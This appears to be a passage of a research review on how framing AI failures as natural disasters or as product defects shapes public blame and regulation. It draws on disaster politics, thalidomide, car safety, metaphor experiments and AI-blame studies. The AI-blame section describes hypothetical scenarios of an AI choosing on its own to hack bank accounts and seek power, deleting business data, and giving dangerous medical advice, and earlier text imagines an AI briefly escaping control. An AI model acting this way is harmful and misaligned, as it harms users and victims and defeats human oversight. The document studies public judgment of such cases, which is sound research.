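If people regarded natural disasters as nobody's fault, voters would rarely punish politicians for them. Researchers can test this idea with election results, which involve real harm and real votes but lack the controls of an experiment. The history of legislation offers some evidence about which failures lead to new rules.

### Do voters excuse leaders for natural disasters?

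In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels (2004) argue that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. Their best-known case is New Jersey in 1916, when sharks killed four people and beach resorts were three-quarters empty in high season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the four shore counties than results in the rest of the state would predict.

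Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, doubted that shark attacks affect how people vote. They examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. They estimated that an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by 0.5 percentage points in the county where it happened, too little to distinguish from chance. They also compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state results from presidential elections with no shark attacks. They found a statistically significant "shark effect" in 27 percent of these cases, though a sound method should produce one in only about 5 percent.

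Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that coastal and inland counties naturally differ, and that their critics had not identified what else could have hurt Wilson on the shore. This reply is weak, because if votes in the two kinds of county often shift differently for unknown reasons, a 3-point gap in one election is poor evidence that the shark attacks cost Wilson votes. Their better reply is that they had never claimed that a typical attack affects elections. In 1916 the attacks ruined local businesses and people explicitly blamed Wilson, and Achen and Bartels think suffering rarely costs votes "unless politicians or groups formulate it as a political problem". This is close to Stone's view of causal stories, and it implies that a natural cause protects leaders only until somebody argues that they should have done more.

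Voters who punish a leader after a disaster may also be behaving sensibly, because a disaster can reveal how competent the leader is. Suppose voters think there is a 60 percent chance that their mayor is competent, and will re-elect her if the chance is above 50 percent. A competent mayor's levees hold in 80 percent of floods and an incompetent one's in 40 percent. After a flood, the chance that she is competent becomes:

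- if the levees hold: (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 75 percent
- if they break: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 33 percent

If an incumbent would win without a flood, a flood can only hurt her, even though nobody blames her for the rain, because it either leaves the result unchanged or makes her lose.

Other research suggests that voters do distinguish between a disaster and the government's response to it. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make it Rain?*, found that Americans punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage but respond more strongly to what those officials do about it. The economist Chris Blattman quotes a similar result from India, where fewer voters punished the ruling party for bad weather if the party had responded vigorously.

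### Who took the blame for Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 after levees and floodwalls gave way. Some of the floodwalls, which the US Army Corps of Engineers had designed, broke before the water reached the top, so they were something like a defective product. President George W. Bush received most of the blame for the slow response, according to *Blame Management* (2010). He tried to deflect it by calling the levee breaches unforeseeable, as a company might plead an act of God in court, but this made things worse for him.

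Blaming other officials worked better. Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008) found in *Shifting the Blame* that national politicians succeeded in presenting the poor response as the state government's fault, although the size of the effect depended on what people already believed.

*Assigning Blame* (Malhotra and Kuo, 2006) reports a May 2006 survey experiment in which 397 American adults ranked seven officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles and some saw both. Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposing party, while information about the officials' responsibilities led to more principled judgments. If people judge AI failures the same way, telling them who had a duty to test a system may affect blame more than calling the system defective. Because the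 ranking task required respondents to blame officials, it could not show how many would have preferred to blame the storm.

Partisan blame can form quickly. In *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, Graham and Singh found partisan blame in the United States within the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. AI companies don't run for office, so party loyalty may have less effect on how people blame them, unless voters come to associate them with one party.

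### Votes for relief, support for prevention

People can blame a leader for a disaster without rewarding anyone for work to prevent another. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined county election results with federal spending records for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties that received more disaster relief, but spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, made no significant difference to its vote.

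The researchers estimated that each 1 percent increase in relief was worth about 0.0045 percentage points. They measured relief on a logarithmic scale, after adding $1 per person so that counties with no relief could stay in the analysis. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would therefore gain the president's party:

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) = 0.77 percentage points

Preparedness was the better investment. The estimated return came from comparing spending over two election cycles with damage in the next, where a cycle means the three years before a presidential election:

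- A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending cost $6.7 million.
- It reduced damage by 0.105 percent of $47.0 billion, or $49.4 million.
- Each dollar therefore saved 49.4 / 6.7 = $7.37 in a single cycle.

Counting the savings in later cycles, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, raised the return on each dollar spent on preparedness to about $15. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average, so additional projects might return less.

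Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters give presidents little reason to prepare for disasters. But relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded shared purposes such as clearing debris. Some voters may simply have rewarded the party that sent them money, in which case their votes would be weak evidence of how they think disasters should be handled.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, of whom 69 percent would put disaster prevention before relief and 20 percent would do the opposite. Prevention was still ahead after respondents had read arguments for both sides, and majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred it. Respondents favoured hypothetical governors who had increased spending on prevention. Actual ballot measures on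 disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

The two studies can be reconciled because researchers can tell survey respondents what prevention is and that a governor paid for it. In ordinary life, television crews film relief as it arrives, but nobody reports on the flood that a new drain prevented. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Their own study is therefore the better guide to what people want, while Healy and Malhotra's better shows which actions benefit politicians.

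So a majority could want companies to test AI systems before release, and politicians could still gain no votes by requiring those tests. However, prevention in these studies mostly meant public spending. A rule that makes a company pay for tests costs taxpayers less, but it gives the company a reason to fight the rule.

### Which disasters change policy

Disasters can change policy even when voters do not demand it, because they give organised groups an opportunity to push for change. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw attention to a problem and often lead people to press for solutions. If a human cause mattered most, only the oil spills and nuclear accidents should have changed policy.

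Seismologists and engineers could tell Congress what to do about unsafe buildings, and in 1977 they helped win a national programme to reduce earthquake losses. Hurricanes caused damage more often, but no comparable group of experts advised Congress about them, so debate after a storm tended to focus on relief. Experts may support a policy without much public demand for it. Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California, while the public is much less aware of it.

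The human-made disasters also differed in the legislation that followed them. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and television showed the dying seabirds and the company responsible. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade. The following year it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised the limits on what polluters had to pay and required new tankers to have double hulls. The operator of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was just as easy to identify after the partial meltdown there in 1979, but the accident left little visible damage. Opponents of nuclear power saw it as a narrow escape, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had worked. Regulators tightened training and emergency planning, but the accident did not lead to a law on the scale of the Oil Pollution Act.

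AI accidents could resemble either case. A faulty system that kills identifiable patients would give campaigners clear victims and a culprit. A system that briefly escapes control and does no lasting harm might make both sides more confident in their existing views.

### Thalidomide: from misfortune to manufacturer

Some people want an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which owes much of its power to the response to thalidomide. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug in 1957 as a safe sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. When doctors noticed an unusual number of babies with shortened or missing limbs, some suspected radiation from nuclear tests. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the injuries to thalidomide. Many parents had seen the injuries as terrible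 luck, but now they could blame a manufacturer. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

Few of thalidomide's victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a drug bill that grew out of his hearings on high prices. In July 1962 his staff helped bring Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. By October Congress had unanimously passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments.

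The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency did not object in time. The law left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices. A 1938 law already required evidence of safety, and Kelsey had used that requirement to hold thalidomide back, so the new requirement to prove effectiveness did not address what had gone wrong. The scandal led Congress to pass a bill it already had before it, and the bill's contents depended on who had been working on it.

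The United States therefore reformed its drug law largely in response to a disaster that had mostly happened elsewhere. Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to near misses this way. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026) describes research in which people blamed political leaders for catastrophes that never occurred, and blamed them more the closer the catastrophe had come. But Kelsey's story also gave the public a heroine and an example of successful prevention, and the voters Healy and Malhotra studied rarely saw prevention succeed.

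### Car safety: from the driver to the design

Car safety required a different shift in blame, because drivers were the obvious culprits. For decades, carmakers and many safety campaigners had blamed crashes mainly on bad driving, and people often joked that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel". The usual remedies were education and policing.

Doctors and engineers shifted attention from what causes a crash to what injures the people inside. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, led research at Cornell University on how the interiors of planes and cars hurt people. Safety researchers came to distinguish the car's collision with an obstacle from the "second collision", when the occupants hit the steering column or dashboard. A driver who was entirely to blame for the first collision might still have no control over how badly the second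 hurt him. This argument made the carmaker responsible for part of the harm without excusing the driver. It would also apply to a chatbot that makes a user's foolish request more dangerous than it needed to be.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought the case for safer cars to a wide audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which began with the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors, which made the Corvair, hired private detectives to investigate him. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised before a Senate subcommittee, and the episode made Nader famous. A federal vehicle safety act became law that September. It allowed the government to set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects.

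It is hard to know how much of the public's anger was about the cars and how much was about the spying. The lawsuits against OpenAI raise the same problem because they allege both defects and deception. The Corvair was also a doubtful example, since a 1972 federal study concluded that the early models handled no worse than comparable cars. By then, standards applied to every new car sold in the country, and the argument about second collisions did not depend on the Corvair.

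### Building codes, flood rules and a company that lost data

These cases suggest that natural disasters lead to relief and product failures lead to prevention, but there are important exceptions. In March 1933, an earthquake in Long Beach, California, wrecked many school buildings a few hours after the pupils had gone home. Within weeks the state passed the Field Act, which put the design and construction of public schools under state supervision. Hurricane Andrew exposed weak construction and poor inspection in Florida in 1992, and the state later adopted a single, stricter building code. After the floods of 1972, Congress required many property owners in flood zones to buy flood insurance if they wanted a federally backed mortgage.

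The two building laws are exceptions. Nobody could regulate the earthquake or the wind, so engineers drew attention to the buildings, which had designers and builders. In effect, they identified a product defect within a natural disaster, as had the earthquake survivors who blamed building firms. The flood law is harder to reconcile with the pattern because it put most of the burden on people at risk.

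There are also cases where a clear culprit did not lead to broad new rules for companies. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, which was easy to blame because it had failed to install an available software fix. Congress soon gave consumers free credit freezes, which help people protect themselves after a theft, but it did not pass a general law on how companies must secure data.

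Thalidomide and car safety are famous partly because laws followed, so they may make product failures seem more likely to lead to laws than they are. Suppose 100 serious product failures led to five laws and 20 hurricanes also led to five. Anyone who studied only the laws would think the two kinds of event were equally likely to produce one, although a hurricane would have been five times as likely to do so. Nobody has a complete list of AI-like failures, so the real rates can't be calculated. The cases also differ in the number of victims, the strength of the industry and whether a bill was ready, and any of these could matter more than how people described the cause.

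The politics of the 1960s were also unusually favourable to regulation. In 1964 about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time or almost always, compared with about one in five in recent years. An AI scandal like thalidomide might make people today just as angry with the company responsible, but they might be less willing to give a federal agency power over it.

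## Experiments on metaphors and analogies in other policy debates

Unlike the history of legislation, experiments can isolate the effect of a metaphor or analogy. Researchers have run them on subjects including crime, nuclear power and war.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both reports gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years.

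The students then suggested what the city should do. In the beast group, 74 percent mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent in the virus group. The other students mainly proposed finding the causes of crime or making social reforms, such as improving schools.

The researchers had predicted this after asking 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. People seem to have applied the same remedies to crime. Both dangers are natural, so the study did not test the effect of comparing a problem to a faulty product. It suggests, though, that natural comparisons can differ a good deal in their effects. The virus, the closer of the two to a pandemic, made people more interested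 in root causes rather than more resigned.

In a second experiment, with 253 adults recruited online, the two reports differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus". The gap was almost as large (71 percent versus 54 percent). The gap disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for one of those words before reading a report without the metaphor.

The position of the metaphor mattered too. When it opened the report, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose to investigate police or prisons rather than schools or the economy. When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31 and 36 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) explain that a metaphor can shape the mental model people use to interpret a message. If so, comparing AI to a hurricane should have more effect in a headline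 than in the closing line.

The same review describes research in which people became more fatalistic about cancer when they read about it as a battle rather than a journey. The researchers suspected that the battle metaphor had also made people think of surrender. A campaigner who urges people to fight a danger could discourage them in the same way.

### Attempts to repeat the crime result

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor used for crime still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) then reported four similar experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a version that simply called crime "a problem". None of the four showed an effect of the metaphor, including the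 largest, which had 1,026 participants.

Reading about crime did seem to change opinions, whichever word the report used. In one of the American experiments, average support for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, about half a standard deviation. But the first question was about the ten largest American cities and the second was about a city with rapidly rising crime, so people may just have been responding to a different situation.

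Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was how to classify one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. In 2011 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), so researchers counted it as enforcement. By 2014 the average rating was 37. Counting it as reform reversed the result for the 350 people in the largest replication who had read the original beast or virus report:

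| Experiment | People | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | 485 | 74% | 56% | +18 |
| 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | +17 |
| 2014, largest replication | 350 | 52% | 58% | −6 |
| The same answers, reclassified in 2015 | 350 | | | +5 |
| 2015, a choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | +8 |

The reclassification was reasonable given the new ratings, but a finding is fragile if it reverses when one policy is relabeled. The last row is better evidence, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky left out the disputed policy and had people choose between street patrols and education reform. The metaphor still had an effect, but it was less than half as large as in 2011.

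A German replication adds little evidence for this effect. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported reproducing it with 115 people. But they tested for a difference only in the expected direction and left out the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to reform and enforcement. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

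To compare these results with other research, we can convert them into SDs. The SD of a yes-or-no answer is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. Averaged over both groups, p was 0.65 in the first experiment of 2011 and about 0.57 in the last one of 2015:

- 2011: 0.18 / √(0.65 × 0.35) = 0.38 SDs
- 2015: 0.076 / √(0.57 × 0.43) = 0.15 SDs

Researchers would need about 700 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. In the largest replication by Steen and colleagues, only about 175 people read each of the original reports. Their results are good evidence against an effect as large as the one reported in 2011, but not against a small one.

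### The average across 91 studies

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a political message that used a metaphor with one that did not. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor implied. The pooled studies did not include the 2011 crime study, because it had no version without a metaphor.

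Effects varied mainly with how much of the message the metaphor shaped. In 55 studies, the researchers changed only some words, for example by using phrases such as "under fire" to describe the euro crisis, and the average effect was 0.04 SDs. In the other 36, the metaphor organised the whole message, as when a news story covers an election as a contest of military-style strategy, and the average effect was 0.22 SDs. The larger figure probably overstates the effect of the metaphor itself, because a story about campaign strategy also contains different information from a story about policies, and readers may respond to that information.

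The two newspaper reports about Ostrell differ by only a few words, so the lower figure seems the better guide to their effect. Detecting a difference of 0.04 SDs would take almost 10,000 readers per group. An article might have more effect if it compared AI to a car throughout and discussed crash tests, recalls and the companies that resisted them, but it would be hard to tell how much of the effect came from the comparison and how much from the history.

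Metaphors affected beliefs (0.29 standard deviations) more than attitudes (0.10), and had no detectable effect on what people intended to do. Beliefs included whom people blamed and how threatening something seemed, while attitudes included which policies they preferred. Calling AI a defective product might therefore change whom people blame for an accident more than it changes their support for licensing. The estimate for beliefs is uncertain, though, with a margin of error of 0.17 standard deviations.

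Brugman and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether participants were students, whether they took part in a laboratory or which country they lived in. But for messages built around a comparison, the effect was smaller on science and education topics, including climate change (0.11 SDs), than on other topics (0.23 SDs). AI could plausibly belong in either group.

The true average may also be below 0.11. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13 SDs, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and book chapters. That gap could be due to chance, but other tests also suggested that small studies were more likely to be published if they found large effects.

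### Comparisons with past accidents and wars

Campaigners often compare a danger to a specific event rather than a general category. In April 2011, weeks after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, Greenpeace hung a banner in New York's Grand Central Station that read "Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?" Indian Point was a nuclear plant in New York State.

*Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) tested comparisons between nuclear accidents in a survey of 2,544 American adults, which asked about nuclear power in general rather than one plant. Some respondents answered without an introduction. Others first heard about Fukushima, in some cases with a comparison to Chernobyl or Three Mile Island. On average, hearing about past accidents made people no more likely to call nuclear power unsafe or to oppose it, and it made no difference which accident the text mentioned.

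Most people already knew that nuclear plants can have accidents, so they may have learned little from a reminder. Comparisons may do more when people face an unfamiliar situation and someone uses the past to argue for a specific response. Boscarino describes an earlier experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, in which students read about a totalitarian country threatening a small democracy. They were more willing to intervene if the text alluded to the Second World War than if it alluded to Vietnam.

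*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans on imaginary foreign crises set in 2030. In one crisis, China invaded Taiwan and the US president proposed a strong military response. Some respondents read only that, while others also read that the president had compared the invasion to Hitler's demands at Munich in 1938, when concessions led to further conquests. Across the three experiments, such analogies raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, or about 0.15 SDs if about half thought so without an analogy.

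Much of this effect may come from giving a reason at all, because the comparison group read no justification. In the third experiment, the Munich analogy persuaded people more than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no more than a recommendation from government experts. An analogy between AI and thalidomide might work no better than a statement that experts want AI systems tested before release.

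The analogy also had to support the president's chosen policy. When he ordered a limited strike on Iran's nuclear facilities, comparisons with the wars in Vietnam and the Philippines made no significant difference. They were arguments against overthrowing Iran's government but not direct arguments for the strike. By the same logic, comparing AI to medicines should help a campaign for approval before release more than a campaign for a ban.

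### Rival messages, firm opinions and time

Outside experiments, people often hear a comparison and soon afterward a rebuttal. Boscarino's survey was similar, in that everyone who heard about Fukushima was also told that some people thought it showed the dangers of nuclear power and that others still considered nuclear power reliable. Among independents, 65 percent then called nuclear power safe, compared with 64 percent of those who had heard no introduction. The opposing argument may have cancelled out the reminder of the accident, but Boscarino could not confirm this because nobody heard only one side. Stronger evidence comes from the 138 experiments that Amsalem and Zoizner pooled, in which competing frames had only small effects on attitudes.

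Firm opinions can make people resist a comparison or even move the other way. Republicans were already the party most favourable to nuclear power, and 75 percent of those who heard about past accidents called it safe, compared with 65 percent of those who did not. Boscarino suggests that they were defending their existing view, but they may instead have responded to the argument for nuclear power in the same introduction. The crime metaphors also seemed to affect some people more than others. In two of the 2011 experiments, 63 percent of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49 percent of answers from Republicans, which is about what chance would produce. But those experiments included only 85 Republicans.

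Blair and colleagues found that most of their analogies worked about equally well for both parties, perhaps because few people have firm opinions about an imaginary crisis. They also cite a study in Chile in which comparing police brutality with repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

The effect of a single comparison probably also fades, although participants in the crime, nuclear and foreign-policy experiments were not questioned again days or weeks later. Brugman and colleagues also used only the first measurement from each study. Polls that Boscarino collected show that even opinions formed around real accidents can change, so one article is unlikely to change opinion for good. Americans' support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 34 percent in May 1986, after Three Mile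 Island and Chernobyl. By 2006, 56 percent viewed nuclear power favourably. The questions differed, and concern about fossil fuels had also grown, so these figures don't show how quickly the accidents lost their influence.

### How much to expect from one message

Suppose that 60 percent of people support licensing AI systems. The SD is then √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, or 49 percentage points, and the averages from the 91 studies correspond to these changes in support:

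| Use of the comparison | Effect (SDs) | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| A few words | 0.04 | 2 points |
| Average of all the studies | 0.11 | 5 points |
| The whole message | 0.22 | 11 points |

One comparison in a message is therefore likely to change support by about 2 to 5 points when researchers measure it immediately. A change of 11 points is possible if the comparison runs through the whole message. If people also hear the other side or already have firm views, the effect could easily be zero, and some groups may move in the opposite direction.

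These figures compare a message that uses a metaphor with one that does not. The gap between the natural-disaster and product-defect framings could be larger or smaller. If one raised support for licensing by 5 points and the other lowered it by 5, the gap would be 10 points. If both raised it by 5, there would be no gap, and an experiment without a neutral message would wrongly suggest that neither framing had an effect.

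## Experiments on who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

When an AI system causes harm, people may blame the system itself. Neither natural-disaster framing nor product-defect framing allows for this, since people don't hold a hurricane responsible for its damage, and when a toaster catches fire they blame the manufacturer, the shop or themselves. Blaming the system could reduce the blame placed on the company, or it could add to the total without reducing the company's share.

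The label "AI" may be enough to make people do it. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave people short stories about a driver whose car had a system to warn of danger. In the main study the system used AI, and in a follow-up the researchers removed the AI label from the same stories. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows how their ratings after a crash changed when the warning system was active rather than inactive:

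| Warning system | Driver's responsibility | System's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | −28 | +47 |
| Without AI | −17 | −14 |

Participants assigned a good deal of responsibility to an active AI system and none to an ordinary one. Yet they overwhelmingly described the AI system as a tool and held it 68 points less responsible than the driver. The AI label had less effect on the driver's responsibility, which fell with both systems. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to one study or the other, so differences between the groups may explain part of the contrast.

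### Dr. A.I. and the home cure

Critics fear that companies will take advantage of this tendency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, but it lost the case. Ungless, Horne and Ross note in *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) that the ruling made the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for its website.

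Much of the concern is about agentive wording, which makes the AI system the doer, as in "the AI recommended a dangerous cure". Such wording can change how people judge one another. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a restaurant fire. Readers blamed Mrs Smith more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Other researchers found that agentive wording made people hold even radon gas, a natural hazard, more responsible for harm.

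Agentive wording, which presents the AI system as the one acting, can go with either framing. In the product version of the Ostrell story, the dispatch system "gave out wrong addresses", even though the word "defective" suggests that its maker is at fault.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the effect on blame for a company. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the story, which left 122. The students read that a company called Health A.I. had released a chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the company had designed the chatbot, and a recommendation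 for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I." Students then rated responsibility from 1 to 100:

| | Agentive wording | Instrument wording | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 | 71 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 | 42 |

The averages barely differ, and blame on the company was slightly higher with agentive wording, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Yet they reported that agentive wording significantly lowered that blame. Their analysis could differ from the averages for two reasons. Many students gave ratings of exactly 0, 50 or 100, so the researchers used a model that uses the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. They also let the effect of the wording vary with how much experience of AI the students said they had.

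Opposite effects on experienced and inexperienced students could cancel out in the averages, as opposite changes in blame and dread can. A model that lets the effect of wording vary with experience could still detect them. That model's estimate for wording alone is usually the effect on people whose experience is coded as zero, so it may differ from the average effect for everyone.

Less experienced students seemed to blame the AI more. The least experienced quarter gave it an average blame rating of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. Agentive wording raised blame on the AI only among students with less experience, perhaps because they had no other idea of how a chatbot works and adopted the one implied by the wording.

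The result for the company is harder to interpret. Petersen and Almor concluded that agentive wording made all the students blame the company less, especially those with more experience. But the model's estimates for the wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, so the effect should weaken or reverse as experience increases. The estimates for blame on the AI have the same pattern of signs. If the researchers coded the wording the same way both times, agentive wording raised blame on the company among the least experienced students and lowered it only among those with more experience. This would fit the raw averages, since most of the students had little experience.

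The sample is also too small to show whether agentive wording changes how much people blame the company. The margin of error on the 3-point difference in company blame is about 8 points, so agentive wording could have lowered blame by 5 points or raised it by 11. A study of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 SDs (12 points) or more. The researchers argued that they had enough participants because their estimate had stopped changing much as they added more, but they checked this only for blame on the AI, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. The wording of the stories is also a problem. Only the agentive version mentioned an "error", and both versions ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have prompted every reader to blame it.

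A larger experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that human-like wording has little or no effect on who is blamed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Among the 718 people who read about language models or recommendation systems, the evidence favoured little or no effect on the ranking of any of the three. But rankings can miss changes in how much people blame each party. Someone who goes from blaming the developer slightly more than the user to blaming it far more gives the same ranking. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found that human-like wording also did not make 954 people more likely overall to trust fictional AI products.

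The 97 people who read Hou and colleagues' catastrophe articles came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence in safety testing. But there was evidence, though only moderate, that the developer's place in the rankings did not change. The data were about three times as likely if it had stayed the same as if it had changed. This suggests that a message can make AI seem more dangerous without increasing blame for the companies that build it.

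### Earlier experiments on paintings and cars

Before chatbots became common, researchers studied the same question with art and cars. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 and said it was "not the product of a human mind". A French art collective received the money, and Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused, got nothing.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used a similar story to compare descriptions of AI as an artist's tool and as an artist in its own right. The agent description led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who had used the AI. When participants divided $400,000 in fines or awards among the people involved, the agent description also led them to give less to the artist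 and more to the technologist.

If this result holds for harmful AI, agentive wording would protect the customer who uses a system from blame, but not the company that develops it. Readers of the Ostrell story might then blame the city less and Ostrell more. But the AI described as an agent also acted more independently than the one described as a tool. A person could reasonably hold an artist less responsible for a painting if the artist had done less of the work.

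The experiments on cars involve a person and a machine that share control. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, and to about the same degree whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. In one study, the machine's average blame rating was 76 when it drove alone, 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it, and 49 when it was supposed to supervise a human.

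The researchers saw the same pattern after a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system crashed in 2016 and killed its occupant. Neither the car nor the driver had braked, but the press focused on an unsubstantiated rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Chatbot companies may likewise escape some blame when a user could have caught the mistake. However, the ratings for the machine combined the car and its manufacturer, so they do not show whether people were excusing the car or the manufacturer.

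### Users, developers and AI agents

More recent studies separate the company from its product. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. What varied was whether the user or the AI had chosen the goal of getting money and the method of hacking. Participants rated blame for each from 0 to 100:

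| Who made the decisions | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the AI much more when it had chosen to commit the crime. Seeking power for itself as well did not increase the blame further, although people who fear losing control of AI worry most about this kind of behaviour.

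Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the story. Participants blamed the user less, especially one who had only asked for money, but blamed the AI almost as much as before. They also considered the developer a major cause of the harm, even though the developer had acted long before the hacking. Blaming an AI system therefore does not stop people from holding its developer responsible.

In one version, the developer had found the danger in tests and released the system anyway, while in another it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally in both, although knowingly releasing a dangerous product seems worse. People may expect a company to know what its product can do, and so see little difference between ignoring a danger and failing to look for it. But only in the version where the developer knew of the danger had the user ordered the hacking, which may have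 drawn some blame away from the developer and hidden a real difference.

Courts cannot hold an AI system legally responsible, so jurors who blame one have to decide what to do with its share of the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100 percent of the fault for accidents involving AI. About 36 percent gave some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault to an AI that had deleted business data, and declined to blame the company separately because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

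The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three participants had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript, but they redistributed the AI's 15 percent very differently:

| | Victim | Company deploying the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave it all to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
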